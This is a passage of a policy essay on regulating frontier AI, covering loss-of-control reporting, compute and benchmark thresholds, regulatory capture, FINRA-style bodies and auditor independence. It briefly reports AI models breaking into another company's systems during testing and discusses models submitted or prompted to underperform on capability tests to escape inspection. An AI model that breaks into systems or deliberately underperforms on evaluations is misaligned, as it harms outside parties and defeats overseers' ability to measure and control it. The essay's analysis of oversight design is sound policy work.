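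If the model broke into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July, the developer would have to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours. The bill does not define that phrase, and a company's lawyers might argue that a model still pursuing its assigned task was not out of control. The Under Secretary could demand a new assessment. The Secretary could halt the model only after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused far less harm than that, although officials could argue that the same abilities might soon cause more.

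An order to isolate the test computers would suit this case better than a complete halt. The Under Secretary could probably get a similar result by making isolation a minimum requirement for every safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for companies that ignored it. But that works only for faults officials have anticipated. For a new fault, they would have the verifier's recommendation and the emergency order, but no dependable power between the two.

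An order against internal use would also be hard to enforce from outside. The verifier's access to systems and staff may be the only practical way to check whether the company has obeyed.

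## Which AI systems a regulator would cover

If a law gives a regulator power over too many models and developers, a university group may have to write safety frameworks and hire auditors for a model that could not hurt anyone. If the law covers too few, a dangerous model can reach the public before any official has looked at it. Some error is unavoidable because thresholds are sharp while most risks vary continuously, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26, but the FRONTIER Act would cover only the larger one.

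### Four ways to draw the line

| Threshold | How to measure it | How a developer could stay below it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Calculate the operations from the model's size and data, or from the chips and hours used | Train on another model's outputs, or leave operations out of the count | Fast, because the same ability takes less computation every year |
| Tested capability | Run the model on standard tests | Submit a version that underperforms | Fast, unless someone keeps replacing the tests |
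| Revenue or spending | Read the developer's accounts | Delay sales, or move work to another company | Slowly, with inflation and the falling cost of training |
| Field of use | Look at what the seller offers the product for | Describe the product as something else | Slowly, because fields such as medicine and banking change little |

Spending is the easiest of these to check. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the law cover developers that have both trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

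The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a developer could not stay below the thresholds by splitting itself up. But its upper tiers apply only to developers with both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and not yet sold anything would have only the lightest duties, even if its staff were already using a very capable model. The June draft was weaker still because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it excluded every developer with revenue below $50 million. A test based on spending alone would avoid this problem.

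Defining coverage by field of use would exempt most software developers and focus regulation on products that could injure a patient or wrongly refuse someone a loan. Like the sectoral regulators, a regulator with this scope would not cover accidents during testing.

### Counting the operations

During training, a model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The total is therefore roughly:

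operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold of 10^26.

The developer can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. If 30,000 of them ran at half that speed for 94 days, they would also perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

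The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method and allow an error of 30% around the reported figure. If American law did the same, the developer in the example could report 9.3 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold, provided this was its honest best estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing rules rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Companies that rent out computing power could provide this check, since they know how many chips a customer used and do not need to see the model.

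*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that none of the existing thresholds covers the computation a model uses when it runs, although many models now give better answers when they can reason for longer. Training computation also no longer reliably indicates which of two models is more capable. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 is clearly more capable.

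### How fast a computing line ages

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. In 2024, Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI and several colleagues estimated that the computation needed was falling by a factor of a little under three each year. If the factor were three, a capability that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take about 1.3 × 10^25 two years later. A new model with that capability would fall below the American threshold but still exceed the European one of 10^25.

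Ho now thinks the computation needed for a given capability falls much faster, by about tenfold a year. He gives this estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the same capability would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations after two years, which is below both thresholds.

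| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after two years | Time to drop below 10^26 | Time to drop below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3 months | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2 months | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1 month | 1.1 years |
| 50-fold | 4.8 × 10^22 | 17 days | 8 months |

These figures are rough. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher estimate than any in the table. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method that help large training runs more than small ones. If that is right, a developer with a small budget gains less than the average rate suggests. But even a halving would take the example below the American line within a few months.

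The largest developers use roughly four times as much computation each year, so a fixed computation threshold covers more and more models, some of which may be ordinary by the time they cross it. It also misses new models that use less computation but have the abilities that alarmed legislators when they wrote the law. A regulator that wants to follow only the few strongest models should raise the threshold. To catch a particular dangerous ability, it should lower the threshold, as *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends.

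The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but never lower them. Yet it directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency, which are mainly a reason to lower the thresholds. This looks like a mistake. The European Commission can change its threshold in either direction.

The bill requires reviews only every two years, which could also be too slow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled what happens when AI does more of the research that improves AI. In 49% of the simulations, progress accelerated without additional chips or researchers. If that happened, a computing threshold might be out of date within months.

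### Whether updated benchmarks solve the problem

The benchmark thresholds in Hassabis's plan would keep working as training got cheaper, but benchmarks wear out too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that models reach the top of most tests within years or even months. Their remedy is to put models and tests on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model with capability C, taking a test of difficulty D, should score about:

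score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose a is 4, and two models have capabilities of 2 and 2.65. On a test of difficulty 1 they score 98% and 99.9%, so the test barely separates them. On a test of difficulty 2.5 they score 12% and 65%. A regulator could keep its threshold at the same point on the scale while replacing easy tests with harder ones.

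A single scale hides differences between models, however. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. An overall threshold of 165 would have covered Astra and exempted Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, which is probably closer to hacking than most of the other skills in the index. A separate threshold for each danger would be safer.

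The secret tests in Hassabis's plan guard against inflated scores, but a developer may instead want a low score, because a high one brings inspections. Ho and colleagues point out that results depend heavily on the instructions a model receives, the software around it and how much computation it may use, so a developer could lower the score without changing the model. The regulator would have to run the tests itself and try to get the best performance it could. Hassabis expects frontier status to carry prestige, which might attract a start-up looking for investors, but probably not a company worried about a delayed release.

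The regulator should update its test questions often, but it should change the level of danger that triggers the rules only when defences change. If it raises the required score whenever the best models improve, the rules will stop covering last year's frontier models, even though those models are as capable as before. That may be reasonable for hacking, once defenders have fixed the flaws those models can find. It is much harder to justify for biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect people from a new virus.

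Even with good benchmarks, regulators need an easy way to decide which models to test, since nobody can test them all. The amount of computation used to train a model is still useful for this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. An earlier paper with the same main title (2024) treats it as a first filter and uses closer tests to choose safeguards.

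European law already works somewhat like this. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot cite its safeguards in support, and its duties continue while officials decide. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. Allowing exceptions in both directions is worth copying. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model has no such exceptions.

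### Four hard cases

**An open-weight model.** Suppose the developer in the example publishes its model's weights, and a stranger retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, using 1% as much computation as the original training. Under the European guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original computation, or 4 × 10^25 operations in this case. The stranger used 1.2 × 10^24, so they don't take on these duties. The original developer still has them, because the European exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk.

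The FRONTIER Act counts the original training together with any later changes. On one reading, every hobbyist who adjusted this model would become a frontier developer and have to publish a report. That would burden many harmless people, and criminals would ignore the requirement. The regulator's best opportunity is to test the model with its safeguards removed before the weights are public.

A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside both laws, whatever its size. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and the European guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, one-thousandth of its general threshold.

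It is uncertain how much a model trained on biological data would help an attacker, since using it well may take expertise that most attackers lack. The model's size is a poor guide to how much it would help. A low compute threshold for models trained on biological data, used only to choose which ones to test, would let officials measure the risk without treating every biology laboratory as a frontier developer.

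**A model made from another's outputs.** In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. Today's models may not compress as well, but CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lists distillation as one reason computation may become a poor guide to risk.

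Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model of the same size. Training takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold of 10^25. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 3 × 10^24. The European Commission leaves out the computation used to train the teacher but counts the computation used to generate the tokens, unless the text is publicly accessible. If the company keeps the text private, its total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the law presumes systemic risk. If it publishes the text, the total is 9 × 10^24 and the presumption does not apply, although the model is identical and would be treated the same under a capability test.

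**A frontier model inside a hospital product.** A software company adapts the model in the first example to summarise patient notes, using 10^22 operations. Because this is far less than a third of the original computation, in Europe the developer remains responsible for the model and the software company is responsible for the product. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) identifies health technology as a field where this rule matters. However, if a foreign developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in Europe and the software company sells the product there anyway, the company also takes on the duties for the model.

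This division of responsibility is sensible because a small software company cannot test a frontier model for its ability to design weapons, and the model's developer may know little about hospital records. A summary that leaves out a patient's allergy is just as dangerous if it comes from a small model, so a hospital product needs rules based on its use, however much computation went into the model.

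### Start-ups and universities

The main argument for exempting small developers is cost. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 million, but 0.1% of the revenue of one that earned $5 billion. Heavy rules might therefore protect large companies from competition. Universities, which produce much of the independent research that a regulator would rely on, usually have no product revenue to pay for audits.

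A threshold of 10^26 operations already exempts nearly all of them. The training run in the example takes about 67 million chip-hours, or roughly $135 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. But if the computation needed falls tenfold a year, a model with the same capability would cost about $1.35 million two years later, even if chips did not get cheaper. Many start-ups and some university departments could afford that. A capability that was dangerous when a large company had it would still be dangerous, and a small organisation may have weaker security against theft.

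The law should exempt weak models rather than small organisations. Most start-ups and universities would still have no obligations, because their models would fall below any sensible capability threshold. For the few whose models reach the threshold, the government could run the tests for free and ask for a short notification instead of a full safety framework. But a developer of any size that finds its model can help someone make a biological weapon should have to tell the regulator and keep the model's weights secure.

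## Who controls the regulator: independence, expertise and capture

A regulator with sensible powers and thresholds can still fail because of who runs it. The companies it oversees may gain control of its decisions, politicians may use it for their own ends, or its staff may know too little to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them, so an agency that hires them gains knowledge but may lose independence. In 2026 the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the federal testing centre, Colin Burns, because Burns had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn (2026) in *A FINRA for AI?*

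### How firms come to control their regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can do things that firms cannot, such as keeping out new competitors. Airlines were one of his examples. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled who could fly the main American routes, approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

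The theory of regulatory capture depends on who has a reason to lobby. Suppose a rule costs each of 200 million customers $1 a year, and four firms share the money equally. Each firm gains $50 million a year, enough to hire many lobbyists, but hardly any customers will write to Congress to save a dollar.

A regulator can be captured without bribery. Rules with high fixed costs can keep small firms out of a market even when officials mean well. Agencies also rely on firms for technical information, and officials who hear mainly from engineers at three companies may come to see the risks as those engineers do. Some officials hope to work in the industry later. One who earns $200,000 and might get a million-dollar job at a developer has a reason not to make enemies there.

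Capture is not inevitable. Congress voted in 1978 to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, although most of the large airlines wanted to keep it. Stigler was also writing mainly about prices and competition. With safety rules, firms may want the regulator to be strict with newcomers or lenient with themselves, and a remedy for one problem can encourage the other. Exempting small developers protects newcomers but does not stop an agency from being lenient with the largest developers.

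### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, and Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state laws he thought were hurting start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

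In July 2026 David Sacks thought Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded regulator had merit and was better than direct government regulation, Kahn reports. By August he was calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, because he expected models to wait in line for their tests. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him on this. In September he told Amodei and Altman that they could slow down without anyone's permission, since their companies were the frontier. He argued that customers and product-liability law already punish unreliable models, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces.

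According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks wrote after Amodei's November proposals that large developers could absorb the fixed costs of the rules, but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

The exemptions in Anthropic's plan address much of this. The company's June framework covers only very large models from companies with high AI revenue or research spending, so a business that adapts a small model for its own use would have no duties under it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had already argued in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and modify. That is a reason to regulate some small models, but doing so would make Sacks's concern about costs more relevant.

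The charge is more convincing as a warning about harm to medium-sized rivals. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would take up 5% of a $1 billion research budget but 0.5% of a $10 billion one. A general slowdown could also protect the current leaders by giving other companies less chance to overtake them. Townhall argues that Meta has the most to lose, since its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

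Sacks also questions the motives of Anthropic's Amodei and Clark, but Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that they sincerely believe what they say about the risks. Sacks himself has financial interests in AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, ethics officials required his venture firm to sell only some of its AI holdings, and its portfolio includes many AI start-ups and a stake in Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI.

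Self-interested people can still be right. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they could sell more illegal alcohol. The bootleggers' profits do not show whether the laws reduced drinking. Likewise, Anthropic might gain from compulsory audits that also prevent accidents. A more useful test is whether a plan includes things its proposer would rather avoid. Amodei's plans include fines that grow with a company's revenue, and his November proposals would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Townhall had criticised his September essay for leaving out product liability.

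Sacks has a better case on the independence of evaluators. He says METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that some of METR's funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, and they do not prove that METR's findings are biased. But they are a good reason for a public agency to choose the evaluators and make them disclose their connections.

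### The stockbrokers' regulator as a test

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Hassabis's proposal, is useful evidence because it has faced industry influence for years. Fees from the industry pay for most of its work. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), its board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who may have no significant business ties to FINRA's member firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can add to, change or cancel its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

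FINRA's critics think it is too lenient with large firms. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". Kahn reports that the consulting firm SLCG found FINRA did not use the label in the first year, although at least 13 firms seemed to deserve it.

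Yet many brokerages would like to get rid of FINRA. Larry Shumbres, who runs a technology company that serves the industry, told The Daily Upside (*Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*) that the advisers and brokers he hears from would all prefer to answer directly to the SEC, partly because it has fewer rules. Firms that had fully captured their regulator would probably want to keep it. A Republican bill in the House would move FINRA's powers to the SEC, which recently lost hundreds of employees and might struggle to take over the thousands of examinations FINRA carries out each year. FINRA therefore inspects firms regularly but punishes the largest ones weakly.

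An AI version of FINRA would probably be easier to capture, because FINRA has thousands of members and there are only a few frontier developers. If five companies split the budget equally, each would provide 20% of it. Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers. This spreads the cost, but Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop frontier models, so some of the largest payers would still be companies the body regulates.

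Thomas would have independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three, but a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. On a board with ten industry governors, a candidate would need six of their votes, so five could block anyone they thought too strict. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but a public selection committee would be safer because it wouldn't give the industry a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain it.

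Competition between members could help with enforcement. Thomas expects each developer to want its rivals examined closely, and the government could step in if the body neglected its work. This may work for rules that affect companies differently, but is less likely to work where a lenient test would save all the leading companies money.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) proposes keeping industry money away from the people who write the standards. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. This division is better because funding a computer cluster gives a company less influence over the result than funding the work of defining "safe". *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory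 bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

### What became of the Treasury plan

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the new body would report to the SEC. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and developers wanted something more predictable than the June restrictions. Officials had not settled how to fund the body or what tests it would run. The SEC knows how to supervise such organisations, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and security arrangements to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

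In August officials circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk had each told Trump they opposed the idea. The Hindustan Times reports that they worried about who would run the body and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk had publicly called Hassabis's plan thoughtful weeks earlier. Trump did not agree to create the body and instead signed the voluntary accord at the end of September.

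An industry can also influence regulation by opposing the creation of a regulator. Some companies wanted a regulator that they would help design, while others wanted none, and none was created. The opponents' worry about concentrated power was reasonable, though having no regulator also suited their interests. Congress could address that worry through the rules for choosing the board.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

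The accord, the Illinois law and the main federal bills all call for external auditors. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

Anthropic's draft bill tries to limit the conflict. It would let developers pay their evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result, according to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report based on Reuters. That would rule out a bonus for a good report, but a company could still switch evaluators the next year. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Even an honest firm might hesitate to risk a contract of that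 size by giving an unfavorable report.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and several other economists found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Inspecting an AI model is harder than measuring pollution, and repeat tests may give different results, but a regulator could easily copy the assignment and payment rules.

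Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, proposed a more ambitious system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve the outcomes, and a regulator whose clients failed to achieve them would lose its licence. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are a limited version of this idea.

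Competition between regulators could produce better tests than a government office would design, and a developer could leave a regulator that was slow or unreasonable. However, the system needs outcomes that the government can measure before a catastrophe happens. Suppose a careless regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one's clients have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless regulator would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with about 99% for the careful one. The government could hardly tell them apart by counting catastrophes. It would have to rely on smaller incidents and surprise inspections, so it would need experts of its own.

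The market would also be very small. If three private regulators shared five developers, at least one would have a single client and would lose all its income if that client left. While there are so few developers, a public agency should choose the evaluators and pay them from a common levy. Private regulators might be more useful later for a larger number of less dangerous models.

### Whether a statute would have restrained the government in June 2026

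An agency that industry cannot control may still serve the politicians in charge of it. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 show how much freedom officials have even without a specialised law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. The letter covered all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, and did not mention the cybersecurity concern behind it.

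The legal basis was a poor fit. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from a few countries, including Russia and China, but did not explain what those uses were, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Rozenshtein thought the government plausibly had the authority but found the facts unclear. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

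The government was even less formal with OpenAI. It asked the company to delay GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and OpenAI made significant changes before the release. Both companies thought the government had gone too far. But OpenAI received only a request, which is much harder to challenge in court than an order.

Anthropic responded to the June letter by supporting a power to block unsafe models under a statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). A statute could also make such orders easier to issue. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last more than twice as long as the June restrictions did, so officials could have used the Act to impose the same restrictions without a judge and on a much clearer legal basis.

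They would have found the decision harder to justify. A jailbreak that also worked on models already on sale, as Anthropic said this one did, would probably not meet the FRONTIER Act's test of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaves the decision to a judge, has a similar standard and would bar agencies other than the Commerce Department from acting, according to Baker Botts.

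Whether a statute restrains officials depends mostly on when a court sees the evidence. Congress could let an emergency order take effect at once but lapse after a week unless a judge approves it. Congress should also require officials to put any request to delay a model in writing and report it to lawmakers. Otherwise, a regulator could phone a developer and secure a delay by threatening to use its formal powers.

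### Presidents can now dismiss the regulators

For most of the past century, Congress could give an agency some independence by protecting its leaders' jobs. The Supreme Court accepted in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) that a president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Court abandoned that approach in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose from Trump's dismissal of another FTC commissioner, so presidents can now remove the leaders of most such agencies at will. Sunstein notes an exception for the Federal Reserve, and possibly a few others, but thinks an AI commission is unlikely to qualify.

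A commissioner who refused to block a model the president disliked could therefore lose the job the same day. Sunstein suggests a president could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for good reason. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would embarrass the president.

The ruling also makes capture easier, because a company that persuades the president no longer has to persuade the agency. The Hindustan Times reports that in May Sacks made a last-minute call that got Trump to scrap a planned order on AI reviews, which surprised the president's chief of staff. Executives who opposed later plans also went directly to Trump. Such calls would have had less effect with an independent commission.

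For Thomas, the main advantage of a private body like FINRA is that the president could not dismiss its board. But the Constitution limits how much power a private body can have. Courts require a government agency to approve its rules, and in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. More government control over the private body makes it easier to defend in court but less independent of the president.

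Congress can still make interference harder to hide. It could require the regulator to publish the reasons for its decisions, and require evaluators to send their findings to Congress and the agency at the same time. It could also fund the agency through a levy that the president cannot easily reduce. These measures would not protect officials from being fired, but a president would have to overrule published evidence instead of quietly replacing the person about to publish it.

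### What expertise costs

An independent regulator still needs to understand the models. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops at around $200,000. The table shows how many engineers different budgets would cover at $1 million a year each, if the money were spent on nothing else.

| Budget | Amount per year | Engineers at $1 million each |
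|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | $10 million | 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | 80 |
| US centre under the draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | 100 |
| Accenture's contract with Anthropic | $200 million | 200 |
| Anthropic's computing commitments, averaged over ten years | About $52 billion | 52,000 |

If the reported figure is right, Anthropic is paying a single evaluator 20 times what the federal government spends on its testing centre. Computing power is also a problem for the centre, whose whole budget would buy 5 million chip-hours at $2 each, about 7% of what it takes to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

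A regulator does not need to match the companies' spending, because testing a model costs much less than building one. It could also require developers to run its tests on their own computers while officials watched. Some experts will accept lower pay for public service, but a fivefold gap will put off many others. Thomas doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million, and sees this as a practical reason to use a private body. Congress could instead make an exception for a few technical staff, which seems simpler than creating a new kind of regulator to avoid the civil service pay scale.

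The industry could fund the regulator without controlling it. A levy of 0.1% on computing spending would raise about $52 million a year from Anthropic's commitments alone, five times the centre's current budget. If the law fixed the rate, a company could not cut its payment after a bad report. The regulator's income would still depend on the industry's growth, so officials might hesitate to order a slowdown. Congress could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a minimum budget.

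Temporary staff from the companies would bring current knowledge, and Thomas would let them help draft technical rules. They should not test their employer's models or those of its direct competitors. The regulator could also make permanent staff wait a year or two before joining a company they had examined, although this would make recruitment harder. Nguyen and colleagues would train more evaluators through scholarships that require a period of public service, and create stable careers so that fewer people treat the work as a step towards a job at a developer.

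Even excellent staff can only judge what they are allowed to examine. Companies now decide on access one release at a time and usually require evaluators to sign confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want multi-year agreements that guarantee both funding and access, including to models that companies use only internally. An evaluator with that much access to every frontier developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies, so it would have to spend part of its budget on protecting what it learned.

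## Weighing innovation against harm when a decision can go wrong either way

Even an honest and well-staffed regulator will make mistakes, because it has to judge a model before anyone knows how people will use it. It can let through a model that does great harm, or hold back one that would have done a lot of good. Raising the pass mark on any given test makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

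Innovation can serve the public interest, so it is misleading to describe these decisions as a choice between the two, as people often do. Innovation here means new products and methods that people can use, such as a model that finds a flaw in hospital software before a criminal does. The public interest is the welfare of everyone a decision affects, whether or not they use the product. If a useful model arrives six months late, the developer loses revenue and the public loses six months of its benefits.

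The right balance can differ between technologies. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous AI models, but he wants medicines agencies to move faster on drugs that AI helps to design. He argues that AI brings dangers nobody has handled before, whereas medicines agencies already know their job but will soon have more work than their present methods can handle.

### The two errors and who gets the blame

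A false approval lets through a product that the regulator should have stopped, and a false refusal stops or delays one that it should have let through. Economists also call these type I and type II errors but disagree about which is which. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, use type I for approving a bad product, while Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, use type II.

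Regulators usually get the blame for false approvals. When an approved drug kills people, journalists can name the victims and Congress can ask who signed the approval. A false approval can end an official's career, whereas a false refusal is usually a "nonevent", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*. Patients who die waiting for a drug may never have heard of it. The free-market group FEE, in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), places them in an "invisible graveyard".

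Viscusi and Zeckhauser ran a training course for officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The officials did not want to base decisions on uncertain estimates of risk, mainly because nobody wanted to be responsible for the next thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. In a separate study, Viscusi asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company and choose between an old drug that killed one patient in 100,000 and a new one with an uncertain risk, for which the best estimate was one in 150,000. Although the new drug would probably kill fewer people, 57% of the judges chose the old one. Most of them thought that a known risk would bring less legal liability.

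An AI regulator might not have the same bias. If it refuses to approve a frontier model, it visibly harms at least the developer, which may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and can reach the president directly. The harm from approving a dangerous model might take years to appear. The regulator could therefore be too lenient with powerful companies until the first disaster and then too strict with everyone.

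A regulator may also make different errors with small and large companies. In Carpenter and Ting's theory, if companies experiment only briefly before they apply, false refusals are concentrated among small companies, and false approvals are more likely for large ones. The pattern reverses when companies experiment for longer.

### A model worth $1 billion a month

Suppose a new model would bring $1 billion of benefit a month for 24 months, after which something better replaces it. There is a probability q that the model is unsafe and would cause $500 billion of harm. For simplicity, an unsafe model brings the same benefits as a safe one. In billions of dollars, the expected value of releasing it immediately is:

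24 − 500q

The regulator could first require a one-month test that catches 80% of unsafe models but wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. A model that fails never goes on sale and is worth nothing. After the test, 23 months of benefit remain. A safe model has a 95% chance of earning them, while an unsafe one has a 20% chance of slipping through and doing its harm. The expected value of testing first is:

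(1 − q) × 0.95 × 23 + q × 0.2 × (23 − 500) = 21.85 − 117.25q

Testing is the better choice when q is above about 0.56%.

| Chance that the model is unsafe | Release immediately | Test first |
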